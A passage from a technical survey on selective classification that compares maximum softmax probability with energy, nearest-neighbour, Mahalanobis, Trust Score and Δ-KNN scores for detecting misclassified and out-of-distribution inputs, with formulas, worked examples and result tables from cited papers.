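| −2 and 2 | 97.7% | 96% | 88% |
| −3 and 3 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.1% |

Even the true class probability reaches only 80% in the first row, because some coin-toss inputs get the right label by luck.

This is an illustration, not a finding about image models. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and its density is unknown. Still, the middle row resembles the CIFAR measurements, where energy had an AUROC between 76.8% and 90.5% for clean errors, far better than guessing but worse than the MSP. The complete reversal in the first row does not occur in those experiments.

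### Combining the two rules

A system that faces both kinds of failure needs both quantities. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the optimal rule for this case. It rejects $x$ when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\Big(1 - \max_y P(y|x)\Big) + c_{\text{out}} \frac{p(x|\text{out})}{p(x|\text{in})} > c_{\text{in}}$$

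Here $c_{\text{in}}$ is the penalty for rejecting an ID input, $c_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for accepting an OOD input, and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for accepting an ID error. Setting $c_{\text{out}}$ to zero gives Chow's rule. If the penalty for accepting an ID error is zero, only the density ratio remains.

In the example with means −1 and 1, setting both $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ to 0.1 makes the left side 0.42 at $x = 0$, 0.065 at $x = 1.5$ and 0.19 at $x = 3$. The rule therefore accepts only $x = 1.5$. It rejects $x = 0$ almost entirely because its label is uncertain, and $x = 3$ almost entirely because such inputs are rare among ID data.

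The MSP cannot replace the density term either. Narasimhan and colleagues consider an input for which all the known classes are equally likely. With ten known classes, the MSP is 0.1 whether the chance that the input belongs to an unknown class is 1% or 99%.

### How the conflict appears in the logits

Energy has a theoretical link to density. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, who proposed the score, treat the negative of each logit as the energy of an input paired with a class. In this interpretation, the energy score, or log-sum-exp of the logits, is the log density of the input plus a constant, while the softmax gives the class probabilities. The same logits can therefore supply an estimate for each task, and the two estimates can disagree:

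| Logits | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp (energy score) | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 10 | 10.31 | 0.73 |
| 6, 1, 0 | 6 | 6.01 | 0.99 |

As with pictures A and B earlier, energy and maximum logit give a higher score to the input whose top two classes are close together, while the MSP gives a higher score to the other. Taken literally, these numbers mean that the first input has 74 times the density of the second and is about 30 times as likely to get a wrong label. Both could be true, as they were at $x = 0$ in the example with overlapping classes. Chow's rule does not depend on density when both inputs are known to be ID.

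Liu and colleagues give a real case in which the extra information helps. A WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR picture an MSP of 1.0 and a house number from SVHN an MSP of 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. That gap of about four units distinguishes the OOD picture, but a gap of nearly the same size in the table above ranks an ambiguous input above a clear one.

They conclude that the MSP is a biased score for OOD detection, because the maximum logit and energy both tend to be higher for ID data and much of that difference cancels out in the MSP. The same cancellation helps the MSP detect errors on ID data.

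The density interpretation is poorly justified for an ordinary classifier, though. The standard training loss, like the MSP, depends only on the differences between logits, so minimising it doesn't require the log-sum-exp to match a real density.

Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless raises the energy score of ID data overall. For each training image, a gradient step raises the true class's logit and lowers the others. With two classes, a small step raises the log-sum-exp if the true class has the larger logit and lowers it if the true class has the smaller one. This may help explain why energy still detects errors much better than chance.

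Zhu and colleagues go further and describe the optimal energy criterion as equivalent to the density-ratio rule. But *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) analyses methods that train on OOD data, and an equivalence for those methods would not carry over to energy computed from a normally trained network. The theory therefore makes it plausible that post-hoc energy harms misclassification detection, but does not prove it.

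### Do OOD scores measure whether an input is OOD?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) doubt that these scores suit even their intended task of detecting inputs from a different distribution. They argue that feature-based methods instead measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and that logit-based methods measure whether the model is uncertain about which known label to assign.

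Their test of feature-based methods used a ResNet-18 trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. The features of dog images overlapped almost entirely with those of cat images, since the network had never been trained to tell the two apart. They scored the images by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for the features' spread. Its AUROC for detecting the dogs was 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

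The models were unusually uncertain about ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given several labels, although these photographs are ID. Logit-based methods separated them from pictures in an OOD dataset with an AUROC of only about 60%. These methods failed in the opposite way on pictures of striped textures, an OOD class on which the models were as confident as on ID data.

Even a perfect density estimate can separate ID from OOD inputs less well than the density ratio. Li and colleagues give an example with ID data from N(0, 1) and OOD data from N(2, 1). Scoring inputs by the exact ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while the density ratio gives 92.1%. The density score wrongly rejects very negative numbers, which are rare in the ID data but even rarer in the OOD data. The two scores rank inputs the same way in the earlier example only because its OOD inputs are spread evenly.

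Li and colleagues did not measure misclassification detection, and only part of their argument applies to it. They object that the MSP reflects uncertainty between known labels, but this is an advantage here because a detector of in-distribution errors should measure that uncertainty. For example, an ImageNet photograph with several valid labels should get low confidence if the test accepts only one of them.

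However, they place energy and maximum logit in the same family as the MSP. This is reasonable for their purpose, but energy can be high when the label is very uncertain, as with the logits (10, 9, 0). Their argument therefore doesn't explain why the MSP and energy perform so differently on ID errors. The two optimal rules explain this difference better.

The problem of overlapping features does carry over. Suppose a network never learned to tell certain cats from dogs. A misclassified cat may then have the features of a typical dog. Zhu and colleagues describe confident misclassifications in much this way. No score computed from those features alone could tell the cat from a correctly classified dog. This limits the MSP as much as it limits energy or distance scores, so it cannot explain the gap between the MSP and those scores.

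### When the two rules agree

The OOD rule and Chow's rule both reject inputs in a sparse region between known classes, such as an unfamiliar object that looks a little like two of them. In Zhu and colleagues' example with two normal distributions, the OOD rule rejects inputs around the midpoint and on the far side of each class, while Chow's rule rejects only those around the midpoint. The overlap fits Hendrycks and Gimpel's observation that errors and OOD inputs both tend to have a lower MSP than correct predictions.

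The rules conflict beyond the outer edge of a class. In the example with means −1 and 1, an input at $x = 10$ is extremely rare, but the probability that it belongs to the class with mean 1 is above 99.9999%. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) notes the same limitation of a softmax layer on its own. The layer can learn to be less confident where classes overlap, but it does not become less confident as inputs move far from the training data.

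*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports that, with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, an estimate based on feature density was less accurate and less well calibrated than the softmax layer. This evidence is indirect, because neither metric measures how well a score ranks errors.

A density score detects ID errors well only if the known classes are far apart and most rare ID inputs lie between them. Unusual pictures that are easy to classify break the second condition. For example, a cat photographed from a strange angle may be rare in the training data but still easy to recognise.

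### Why the MSP falls short of the ideal

If the softmax probabilities were the true class probabilities, ranking by the MSP would be optimal for ID errors. The ranking would still be optimal if the values were wrong but their order was right. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) states this condition formally: one prediction should have at least as much confidence as another exactly when it is at least as likely to be correct.

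Calibration in the usual sense is weaker than this. It requires, for example, that 80% of predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A classifier with 80% accuracy could meet this requirement by assigning 0.8 to every picture, but its AUROC would be 50%. In a less extreme case, a group of pictures all have an MSP of 0.8, but half have a 99% chance of being classified correctly and half have a 61% chance. The group is perfectly calibrated, but the MSP cannot separate the two halves. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* calls the loss from such mixing the grouping loss. A calibrated MSP is optimal only if this loss is zero.

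Experiments confirm that better calibration need not improve the ranking. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, focal loss, a training loss that gives less weight to easy examples, cut the calibration error of ResNet110 on CIFAR-100 from 14.98% to 5.66%, but AUROC barely changed, at 84.63% against 84.91% for normal training. In the 2023 calibration study, label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.76% to 81.89% with ResNet110 and from 92.02% to 86.01% with the newer ConvMixer. Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods reduce confidence on all pictures, which erases information about how hard each one is.

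Rabanser and Papernot similarly found that temperature scaling, which is applied after training, improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but hardly changed the quality of the ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most, because the average can reorder the predictions.

Training also gives real networks few examples of their own errors, because they often classify nearly all their training pictures correctly. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu and colleagues observed that late in training, the test accuracy of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 kept rising while the MSP's AUROC fell. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* describes standard datasets as having little inherent ambiguity between classes. If so, many errors on them probably come from the network's limitations rather than from ambiguous pictures. The softmax then has to estimate the network's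 reliability, which is harder than estimating a picture's ambiguity.

The MSP of a normally trained network can rank right and wrong predictions much worse than the same architecture allows. Zhu and colleagues also trained ResNet110 with a method that seeks flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes barely affect the loss. On CIFAR-10, accuracy hardly changed, from 94.30% to 94.36%, but the MSP's AUROC rose from 90.13% to 94.07%. A post-hoc score could still beat the MSP without contradicting Chow's rule, but it would have to add information about whether the predicted label is correct, and the input's familiarity alone may not provide that.

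## Do nearest-neighbour distances help or harm?

Distance scores such as KNN rate an input by how close its features are to those of the training data. This measures familiarity fairly directly, so the two optimal rules suggest that distance scores should detect clean errors badly. The results are more mixed than those for energy and maximum logit. KNN does slightly better than the MSP on CIFAR-10, but worse on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a set of product reviews. Researchers have also redesigned distance scores to detect errors. The newest designs beat the MSP on clean ImageNet with two large pretrained networks, but not with an ordinary ResNet-50.

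### How the KNN and Mahalanobis scores work

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed the KNN score as a post-hoc OOD detector. It works as follows:

1. Run every training image through the trained network and store its features $\phi(x)$ from the layer just before the logits. For the ResNet-18 in the paper, that is 512 numbers per image.
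2. Divide each feature vector by its length, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2$. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Compute the normalised features $z^*$ of the test image in the same way, and sort the training vectors by their Euclidean distance from $z^*$.
4. Take the distance to the $k$-th nearest vector, $z_{(k)}$, and reverse its sign, so that closer images score higher:

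$$s_{\text{KNN}}(x^*) = -\lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

5. Accept the image if the score reaches a threshold. The usual threshold lets about 95% of ID images through, so setting it requires no OOD images.

Sun and colleagues found that distances between a standard classifier's raw features worked poorly, and they describe normalisation as one of the keys to the method. Normalisation removes the length of the feature vector. Longer vectors tend to produce larger logits, so KNN drops some of the information about logit size that energy and maximum logit keep. This may be one reason why KNN harms misclassification detection less than those two scores do on CIFAR, though no experiment has isolated the effect.

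KNN was designed for OOD detection, and on CIFAR-10 it reached an average AUROC of 94.55% over five OOD datasets, compared with 90.86% for the MSP on the same network.

KNN never uses the labels of the neighbours, nor the label that the classifier predicted. Suppose a classifier calls two pictures "cat", and $k$ is 4:

| | Picture C | Picture D |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to the four nearest training pictures | 0.20, 0.24, 0.27, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 |
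| Labels of those pictures | cat, cat, cat, cat | cat, dog, dog, cat |
| KNN score | −0.30 | −0.22 |

Picture D gets the higher score because it lies in a denser region, although half of its neighbours are dogs. A simple vote among the neighbours would give picture C the higher score.

The Mahalanobis score is an older alternative. It summarises each class $i$ by its average feature vector $\mu_i$ and describes the spread around these averages with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes:

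$$s_{\text{MDS}}(x) = \max_i \; -(\phi(x)-\mu_i)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_i)$$

The matrix gives deviations less weight in directions where features naturally vary more. A deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance along a direction with a standard deviation of 2, but 4 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. Labels determine the class averages, but the score uses the nearest average even if the classifier predicted another class.

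The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Sun and colleagues tested the features statistically and rejected that assumption. The score also performed inconsistently on their CIFAR-10 network, with an OOD AUROC of 98.63% on one dataset and 69.56% on another.

### Clean errors on CIFAR

The RCL paper has the most direct comparison of KNN with the MSP. Zhu and colleagues applied both to the same networks and averaged the results over five runs. The table covers only clean test data, with AUROC in percent and AURC multiplied by 1,000.

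| Dataset and network | MSP: AUROC | KNN: AUROC | MSP: AURC | KNN: AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.43 | 90.73 | 8.96 | 8.06 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 93.29 | 93.95 | 4.52 | 3.90 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.80 | 81.97 | 90.38 | 101.22 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 88.47 | 87.15 | 46.49 | 49.52 |

WRN-28-10 is a WideResNet. With both networks, KNN helps on CIFAR-10 and harms on CIFAR-100.

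On CIFAR-10, three metrics improve with both networks, which suggests that KNN has a real but modest benefit. The AUROC gains are small, and the 0.30-point gain with ResNet110 could be noise on its own. AURC also falls, by 10% with ResNet110 and 14% with the WideResNet. FPR95 in the RCL paper is the share of correct predictions that a user would reject to catch 95% of the errors. With ResNet110, KNN cuts that share from 45.72% to 38.14%.

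On CIFAR-100, the same share rises from 52.07% to 59.72%. KNN still does less harm than energy. With ResNet110, KNN loses 2.8 points of AUROC, while energy loses 6.9. KNN detects clean errors better than energy in all four settings.

Zhu and colleagues call KNN unstable, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the MSP. They saw the same pattern with networks trained specifically to detect misclassifications, but KNN improved OOD detection in every setting, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. When they mixed equal numbers of errors and OOD images, the gain and the loss on CIFAR-100 roughly cancelled. With ResNet110, the AUROC was 83.56% for KNN and 83.60% for the MSP. With the WideResNet, it was 86.97% for KNN and 86.66% for the MSP.

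### Pretrained networks, ImageNet and text

*The Devil Is in the Wrongly-classified Samples* (Cen, Luan and colleagues, 2023) tested KNN on a ResNet50 pretrained on a much larger image collection and then trained on CIFAR-100. KNN lowered AUROC for clean errors from 89.58% to 83.08%, more than twice the drop in the RCL paper, but raised AUROC for separating correct predictions from OOD images from 90.64% to 94.86%. Stronger pretrained features therefore don't remove the conflict, at least in this network.

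The evidence on ImageNet and text comes from *Know When to Abstain*, by Heng and Soh. They tested three image classifiers and one text classifier:

- CLIP, the vision-language model described earlier, which needs no training on ImageNet's labels.
- EVA, a very large pretrained vision transformer that did learn those labels.
- A standard ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet.
- DistilBERT, a small language model that predicts the star rating of an Amazon review.

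These are the AURCs (times 1,000, lower is better) on clean test data:

| Model and data | MSP | KNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 90.8 | 105 | 113 |
| EVA, ImageNet | 33.2 | 40.0 | 40.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 96.7 | 288 | 212 |
| DistilBERT, Amazon reviews | 122 | 194 | 206 |

Both distance scores do worse than the MSP in every row, and the ResNet-50 result is the most extreme. Heng and Soh also report a normalised AURC, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 corresponds to the classifier's overall error rate, the average result of a random ranking. The MSP scored 0.248 and KNN scored 1.08, so relying on KNN would be slightly worse than rejecting images at random.

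That figure needs some caution, because it comes from one network and one implementation, and KNN did much better than random in the CIFAR experiments. The losses with CLIP and EVA are smaller and look more typical. Still, there is a loss with all four models, and the reviews show that the harm is not specific to images.

The same tests add to the evidence on logit-based scores. With the ResNet-50, AURC was 127 for maximum logit and 163 for energy, so a second research group has also found that post-hoc energy detects clean errors less well than the MSP baseline. With CLIP, energy reached 142, but maximum logit tied with the baseline at 90.8. The tie may be due more to the baseline than to maximum logit, for reasons that also matter for the redesigned distances.

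### Why KNN might help on one dataset and harm on another

Cen and colleagues provide a clue about where errors lie. They measured how well a score separated each pair of three groups of test images: correct ID predictions, wrong ID predictions and OOD images. With a ResNet50 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 85.68% for correct against wrong predictions and 84.69% for correct predictions against OOD images. For wrong predictions against OOD images, the AUROC was 50.64%, about the same as guessing. The pattern was similar in a network that recognises human actions in video, where the AUROC for wrong predictions against OOD samples was 54.19%.

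Wrong predictions look like unknown classes when judged by the MSP alone. But Cen and colleagues found that, in feature space, wrong predictions resembled correct ones more than they resembled OOD images. Features of correct predictions were closest to the training data, followed by those of wrong predictions and then those of OOD images. They conclude that wrong predictions and OOD images look similar because of how the scores measure uncertainty, not because of their features.

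This fits KNN's behaviour well. OOD images lie furthest from the training data, so distance detects them easily. Errors lie only a little further out than correct predictions, so distance detects them less reliably. Cen and colleagues also produced this trade-off with softmax alone. Raising its temperature from 1 to 20 in the pretrained network improved AUROC for OOD images from 90.64% to 93.99%, but lowered it for errors from 89.58% to 84.99%.

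The clue doesn't explain why CIFAR-10 should be an exception. There are at least three possible explanations, and the evidence for each is indirect.

In the one-dimensional example, low density was a useful sign of error only when the classes were far apart. CIFAR-10's classes are broad and mostly distinct, whereas CIFAR-100 includes several kinds of tree and several kinds of fish, so class separation is the most natural explanation for the difference between the two datasets. But none of these studies both varied the separation and measured errors on clean test data.

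Sun and colleagues found that contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together, cut KNN's average FPR95 for OOD images on CIFAR-10 from 29.15% to 11.07%. They did not test whether it also helped KNN detect misclassified images. Tighter classes might even make these errors harder to detect, by pulling misclassified images closer to correctly classified ones.

The number of classes alone doesn't explain when KNN harms misclassification detection. KNN did harm on data with 100 or 1,000 classes and helped on data with 10, but it also raised AURC from 122 to 194 on the Amazon reviews, which have only five possible ratings. Four-star and five-star reviews often read much alike, so a review can be both very typical and very hard to label. Class separation is therefore a more likely explanation than class count. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 can't isolate the effect of class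 count, because CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class (500 against 5,000). A better test would train one architecture on 10, 50 and 100 classes with the same number of images per class.

**The choice of $k$.** Sun and colleagues chose 50 neighbours for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, using a validation procedure designed for OOD detection. These numbers equal 1% of a class on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100, so on CIFAR-100 the distance depends much more on how spread out the whole class is than on the image's immediate surroundings. A smaller $k$ might therefore work better for detecting errors on CIFAR-100. This is easy to test because it requires no retraining, but none of the comparisons above isolates the effect of $k$.

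### The Trust Score compares the predicted class with its nearest rival

One obvious repair is to use the labels. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, did this four years before the KNN score appeared. Their Trust Score first removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the most isolated training examples in each class, which may be outliers. If $H_c$ is what remains of class $c$, $h(x)$ is the predicted class and $d$ is the distance to the nearest remaining example, then

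$$\xi(h, x) = \frac{\min_{c \ne h(x)} d(x, H_c)}{d(x, H_{h(x)})}$$

The predicted class is the closest when the value is above 1. A value below 1 means that another class is closer, so the prediction may be wrong.

Picture D above is 0.15 from the nearest cat and 0.18 from the nearest dog, so its Trust Score is 0.18/0.15, or 1.2. If the nearest picture to C from any other class is a dog at a distance of 0.60, C's score is 0.60/0.20, or 3. The Trust Score therefore ranks picture C above picture D, which reverses KNN's order.

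Dividing the distances has a drawback, which shows up in the earlier one-dimensional example with class means at −1 and 1. Jiang and colleagues allow distance to a class centre as a variant, and it makes the arithmetic simple:

| Input | Distance to the other class / distance to the predicted class | Trust Score | Probability of the likelier class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 1 / 1 | 1 | 50% |
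| $x = 1.5$ | 2.5 / 0.5 | 5 | 95.3% |
| $x = 3$ | 4 / 2 | 2 | 99.75% |
| $x = 10$ | 11 / 9 | 1.2 | over 99.9999% |

The Trust Score correctly ranks $x = 0$ last, whereas a density score would rank it first. But it still gives lower scores to inputs that are rare and easy to label, because the ratio approaches 1 as an input moves away from both classes. In this example, subtracting the squared distances would give $4x$ for positive $x$, which ranks the inputs in the right order.

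Jiang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier when the score is high enough and disagrees with it when the score is low enough. The proof requires a lot of training data, classes that lie near low-dimensional surfaces, and a margin condition under which a class that is clearly closer is also more probable. They point out that this doesn't guarantee that the score will detect errors. Even the best possible classifier is often wrong where classes overlap, so a prediction can agree with it and still be incorrect.

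Jiang and colleagues found that the Trust Score consistently beat the model's own confidence on small tabular datasets, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. In a test on handwritten digits, the benefit shrank as further training made the network more accurate. It also shrank on larger images, with little or no improvement on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and they describe CIFAR-100 as essentially a negative result. The results were similar whether they computed the score from the logits, the layer before them or that layer compressed to 20 dimensions.

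The Trust Score did worse in later results. In the OpenMix paper, Zhu and colleagues reprint figures for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, from a 2021 paper on the method behind ConfidNet. The Trust Score's AUROC was 87.87% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.18% for the MSP, and 84.41% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.85%. The standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.41 points, so the losses are too large to be chance.

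Knowing the neighbours' labels is therefore not enough to beat the MSP on CIFAR. The CIFAR-10 result is especially surprising because plain KNN beat the MSP there on newer networks. The networks and settings differ too much to conclude that using labels made things worse, but a score based on only the nearest example in each class may be noisy. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) instead finds several nearest neighbours in every class, converts their distances into similarities, and combines these with the classifier's probabilities.

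### Adding examples of unknown classes

FS-KNN, which Cen and colleagues developed as a baseline, goes the other way and gives the distance score more information about OOD images. The "FS" stands for few-shot, because the user supplies one or five example images from each unknown class. The score then compares two cosine similarities, which for normalised features rank neighbours in the same order as Euclidean distance:

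$$u_{\text{FS-KNN}}(x) = 1 - S^{(K)}_{\text{train}}(x) + S^{(K)}_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Here $S^{(K)}_{\text{train}}$ is the $K$-th largest similarity to a training image, and $S^{(K)}_{\text{ref}}$ is the $K$-th largest similarity to an example OOD image. This is an uncertainty score, so a high value leads to rejection.

Cen and colleagues tested it on the pretrained ResNet50, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and TinyImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet pictures, as the OOD data. They also tested SSD, which uses the Mahalanobis distance to both the training images and the examples. These are the AUROCs, in percent, with five examples per unknown class where the method uses them:

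| Score | Correct against wrong | Correct against OOD | Correct against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.58 | 90.64 | 90.51 |
| KNN | 83.08 | 94.86 | 93.45 |
| FS-KNN | 79.58 | 97.20 | 95.09 |
| SSD | 70.14 | 98.32 | 94.95 |

Each row is better than the one above it at detecting OOD images and worse at detecting errors. SSD detects OOD images almost perfectly, but scores over 19 points below the MSP at detecting errors. Using one example per class instead of five reduces both effects slightly.

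A likely reason is that the extra term measures something unrelated to whether a known label is right. CIFAR-100 has a class for wolves but none for dogs. If the examples include dogs, a correctly classified image of a wolf may get a lower confidence score because it resembles them, while an image of an oak misclassified as a maple keeps its score.

This harm is hard to see in the last column. The AUROC of a test that combines two kinds of failure is the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. The figures in the table imply that errors made up only about 12% of the failures in this test. With equal numbers of each kind, the MSP would have had an AUROC of 90.1%, KNN 89.0%, FS-KNN 88.4% and SSD 84.2%, which reverses the order of the first three rows. Unified results for distance scores are hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of errors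 among the failures.

Cen and colleagues recognised the problem and paired FS-KNN with the MSP, which brought AUROC for detecting errors back up to 87.98%, still 1.6 points below the MSP alone.

### Comparing correct and wrong training examples

Heng and Soh ask whether an image lies nearer to training images that the classifier got right or to ones that it got wrong, rather than whether it lies near the training data.

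Their argument rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. In this case, the hypotheses are that a prediction is correct and that it is wrong. Let $p_c$ be the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and $p_w$ the density of those it gets wrong. The lemma states that, among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, the one that accepts the fewest errors ranks inputs by

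$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

Any increasing function of this ratio, such as its logarithm, gives the same ranking. The lemma requires both densities to be positive over the same region. The ranking is optimal only if the densities are known, and in practice they have to be estimated.

Δ-KNN uses the classic nearest-neighbour estimate of density. Suppose the training set has $N_c$ correctly classified and $N_w$ misclassified images, with features in $d$ dimensions. Let $u_k$ and $v_k$ be the distances from the test image to its $k$-th nearest neighbours in these two groups. If $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, the estimates are

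$$\hat p_c = \frac{k}{N_c V_d u_k^d}, \qquad \hat p_w = \frac{k}{N_w V_d v_k^d}$$

Dividing one by the other cancels $k$ and $V_d$. Taking the logarithm then gives

$$\log \frac{\hat p_c}{\hat p_w} = d\,(\log v_k - \log u_k) + \log\frac{N_w}{N_c}$$

The last term is the same for every image, so it cannot affect the ranking, and neither can the factor $d$. That leaves the score:

$$s_{\Delta\text{-KNN}}(x) = \log v_k - \log u_k$$

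Suppose picture C's fourth-nearest correctly classified neighbour is at a distance of 0.30 and its fourth-nearest misclassified one is at 0.75. Its score is log(0.75/0.30) = 0.92. Picture D, with corresponding distances of 0.22 and 0.25, scores only 0.13 because the classifier has often failed on similar pictures. In practice, Heng and Soh average the log distances over the $k$ nearest neighbours in each group, which improved the results slightly.

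The proof that Δ-KNN is optimal holds only in the limit where both groups and $k$ grow without bound and $k$ becomes a vanishing fraction of each group. It also requires the densities to be continuous and bounded away from zero. Heng and Soh acknowledge that finite datasets may not satisfy these conditions.

Δ-MDS applies the same idea to the Mahalanobis distance. It fits one set of class averages and a shared covariance to the correctly classified training images, and another to the misclassified ones, grouped by their true class:

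$$s_{\Delta\text{-MDS}}(x) = \max_i\big[-D^2(x;\mu_i^c,\Sigma^c)\big] - \max_i\big[-D^2(x;\mu_i^w,\Sigma^w)\big]$$

where $D^2(x;\mu,\Sigma) = (\phi(x)-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu)$. This is optimal if correct and wrong predictions both have normally distributed features. The proof treats each group as a single normal distribution, while the score picks the nearest of many class averages, so the match is only approximate for a real classifier.

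### Results on clean data

The table below gives AURCs (times 1,000) on clean test data. It includes the logit margin, the gap between the top two logits, because this is the harder baseline to beat.

| Model and data | MSP | Logit margin | Δ-KNN | Δ-MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 90.8 | 48.3 | 46.0 | 50.0 |
| EVA, ImageNet | 33.2 | 23.3 | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 96.7 | 86.1 | 153 | 130 |
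| DistilBERT, Amazon reviews | 122 | 124 | 124 | 127 |

Both redesigned scores compare correctly classified examples with misclassified ones instead of measuring distance alone, and both improve greatly on the originals. Δ-KNN lowers KNN's AURC from 105 to 46.0 with CLIP and from 288 to 153 with the ResNet-50.

Δ-KNN and Δ-MDS comfortably beat the MSP with CLIP and EVA, but they do slightly worse than it on the reviews and much worse with the ResNet-50, the only one of the three image models without large-scale pretraining. Heng and Soh included the ResNet-50 to show that their gains don't depend on such pretraining. That holds for the versions that add the logit margin to the distance, which had the lowest AURCs with this network, but not for the distances alone.

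The wins are also less impressive than they look, because the MSP was probably a weak baseline for these models. With CLIP, the simple logit margin cuts the AURC nearly as much as Δ-KNN does, and with EVA it does better than either distance score. For CLIP, the MSP column contains MCM, a close relative of the MSP based on the similarity between the image and each class description. MCM has the same AURC as the maximum logit, which suggests that its softmax was nearly flat and that a strong runner-up class barely lowered the score. EVA is very accurate, and 32-bit rounding can weaken the MSP of such networks, though that may not be the cause here.

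### Results under covariate shift

Heng and Soh designed their scores mainly for covariate shift. Their tests mix clean ImageNet pictures with altered ones, so the results are weaker evidence about errors on clean images. The table shows two of the mixtures, one with sketches of the same 1,000 classes and one with severe corruptions such as blur and noise. The values are again AURCs times 1,000.

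| Model and added pictures | MSP | Logit margin | KNN | Δ-KNN | Δ-MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, sketches | 123 | 68.4 | 141 | 75.5 | 82.8 |
| CLIP, corruptions | 151 | 126 | 167 | 121 | 125 |
| EVA, sketches | 81.5 | 59.0 | 71.5 | 59.1 | 57.6 |
| EVA, corruptions | 64.1 | 55.0 | 67.7 | 57.4 | 55.0 |
| ResNet-50, sketches | 234 | 245 | 402 | 360 | 303 |
| ResNet-50, corruptions | 226 | 224 | 462 | 339 | 273 |

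Plain KNN beats the MSP in one row, EVA on sketches, although it loses to the MSP with EVA on clean ImageNet. This makes sense because sketches look unlike the training photographs and are also more likely to be misclassified, so unfamiliarity becomes a better sign of error. The effect isn't dependable, since KNN still loses in the other five rows.

The redesigned scores again beat the MSP with CLIP and EVA but not with the ResNet-50. Adding reviews from a shifted test set to the clean ones also left the order unchanged for DistilBERT, with the MSP at 139, Δ-KNN at 142 and Δ-MDS at 144.

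The Neyman–Pearson argument only partly explains the gains under shift. It covers shifted data if $p_c$ and $p_w$ describe the shifted test set, but Δ-KNN and Δ-MDS estimate both densities from ordinary training photographs. Experiments show that both methods still work for CLIP and EVA, but the theorem doesn't imply this.

### Accurate networks leave few errors to learn from

Δ-KNN and Δ-MDS need examples of the classifier's mistakes, but accurate networks make few on their training images. In the OpenMix paper, Zhu and colleagues raise this objection to methods that train a second network to recognise mistakes, which is why they used VGG-16 when comparing against such a method. The objection applies equally to the Δ scores, but not to the Trust Score, which needs only labels.

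A CIFAR-10 network that gets 99.9% of its 50,000 training images right makes 50 errors on them, or about five per class. If Δ-KNN used $k = 25$, the 25 errors nearest to any test image would be half of all the errors, so $v_k$ would contain little information about the image's surroundings. Δ-MDS would have to estimate a covariance matrix for hundreds of features from 50 points, which is impossible without further assumptions.

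CLIP largely avoids this problem. It did not learn ImageNet's labels, so it probably misclassifies well over 100,000 of the 1.2 million training images, and those mistakes should resemble the ones it makes on test images. This may partly explain why the Δ scores do so well with CLIP. It can't be the whole explanation, because they also beat the MSP with EVA, which did learn the labels.

Heng and Soh tested how many labelled images their methods need, but only with CLIP and with the logit margin added to each distance score. With Δ-KNN, AURC rose from 39.8 with all the labelled images to 45.8 with 1% of them and 48.1 with 0.1%, roughly one image per class. The last figure is practically the same as for the margin alone, so adding the distance score did no harm even with so few images. Δ-MDS was more sensitive to the number of images, and its AURC rose from 41.3 with all of them to 105 with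 1%, more than twice that of the margin alone.

One remedy is to collect errors on labelled images kept out of training, since a network makes mistakes on these at about the same rate as on test data. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, 10,000 held-out images would provide about 500 errors. But on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this would remove a fifth of the training images, and the loss of accuracy could outweigh the gain from better ranking. None of the Δ results above come from CIFAR, so it is unclear whether these scores would beat the MSP on the datasets that provide most of the evidence about OOD scores.

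## Why does outlier exposure weaken misclassification detection, and does OpenMix repair it?
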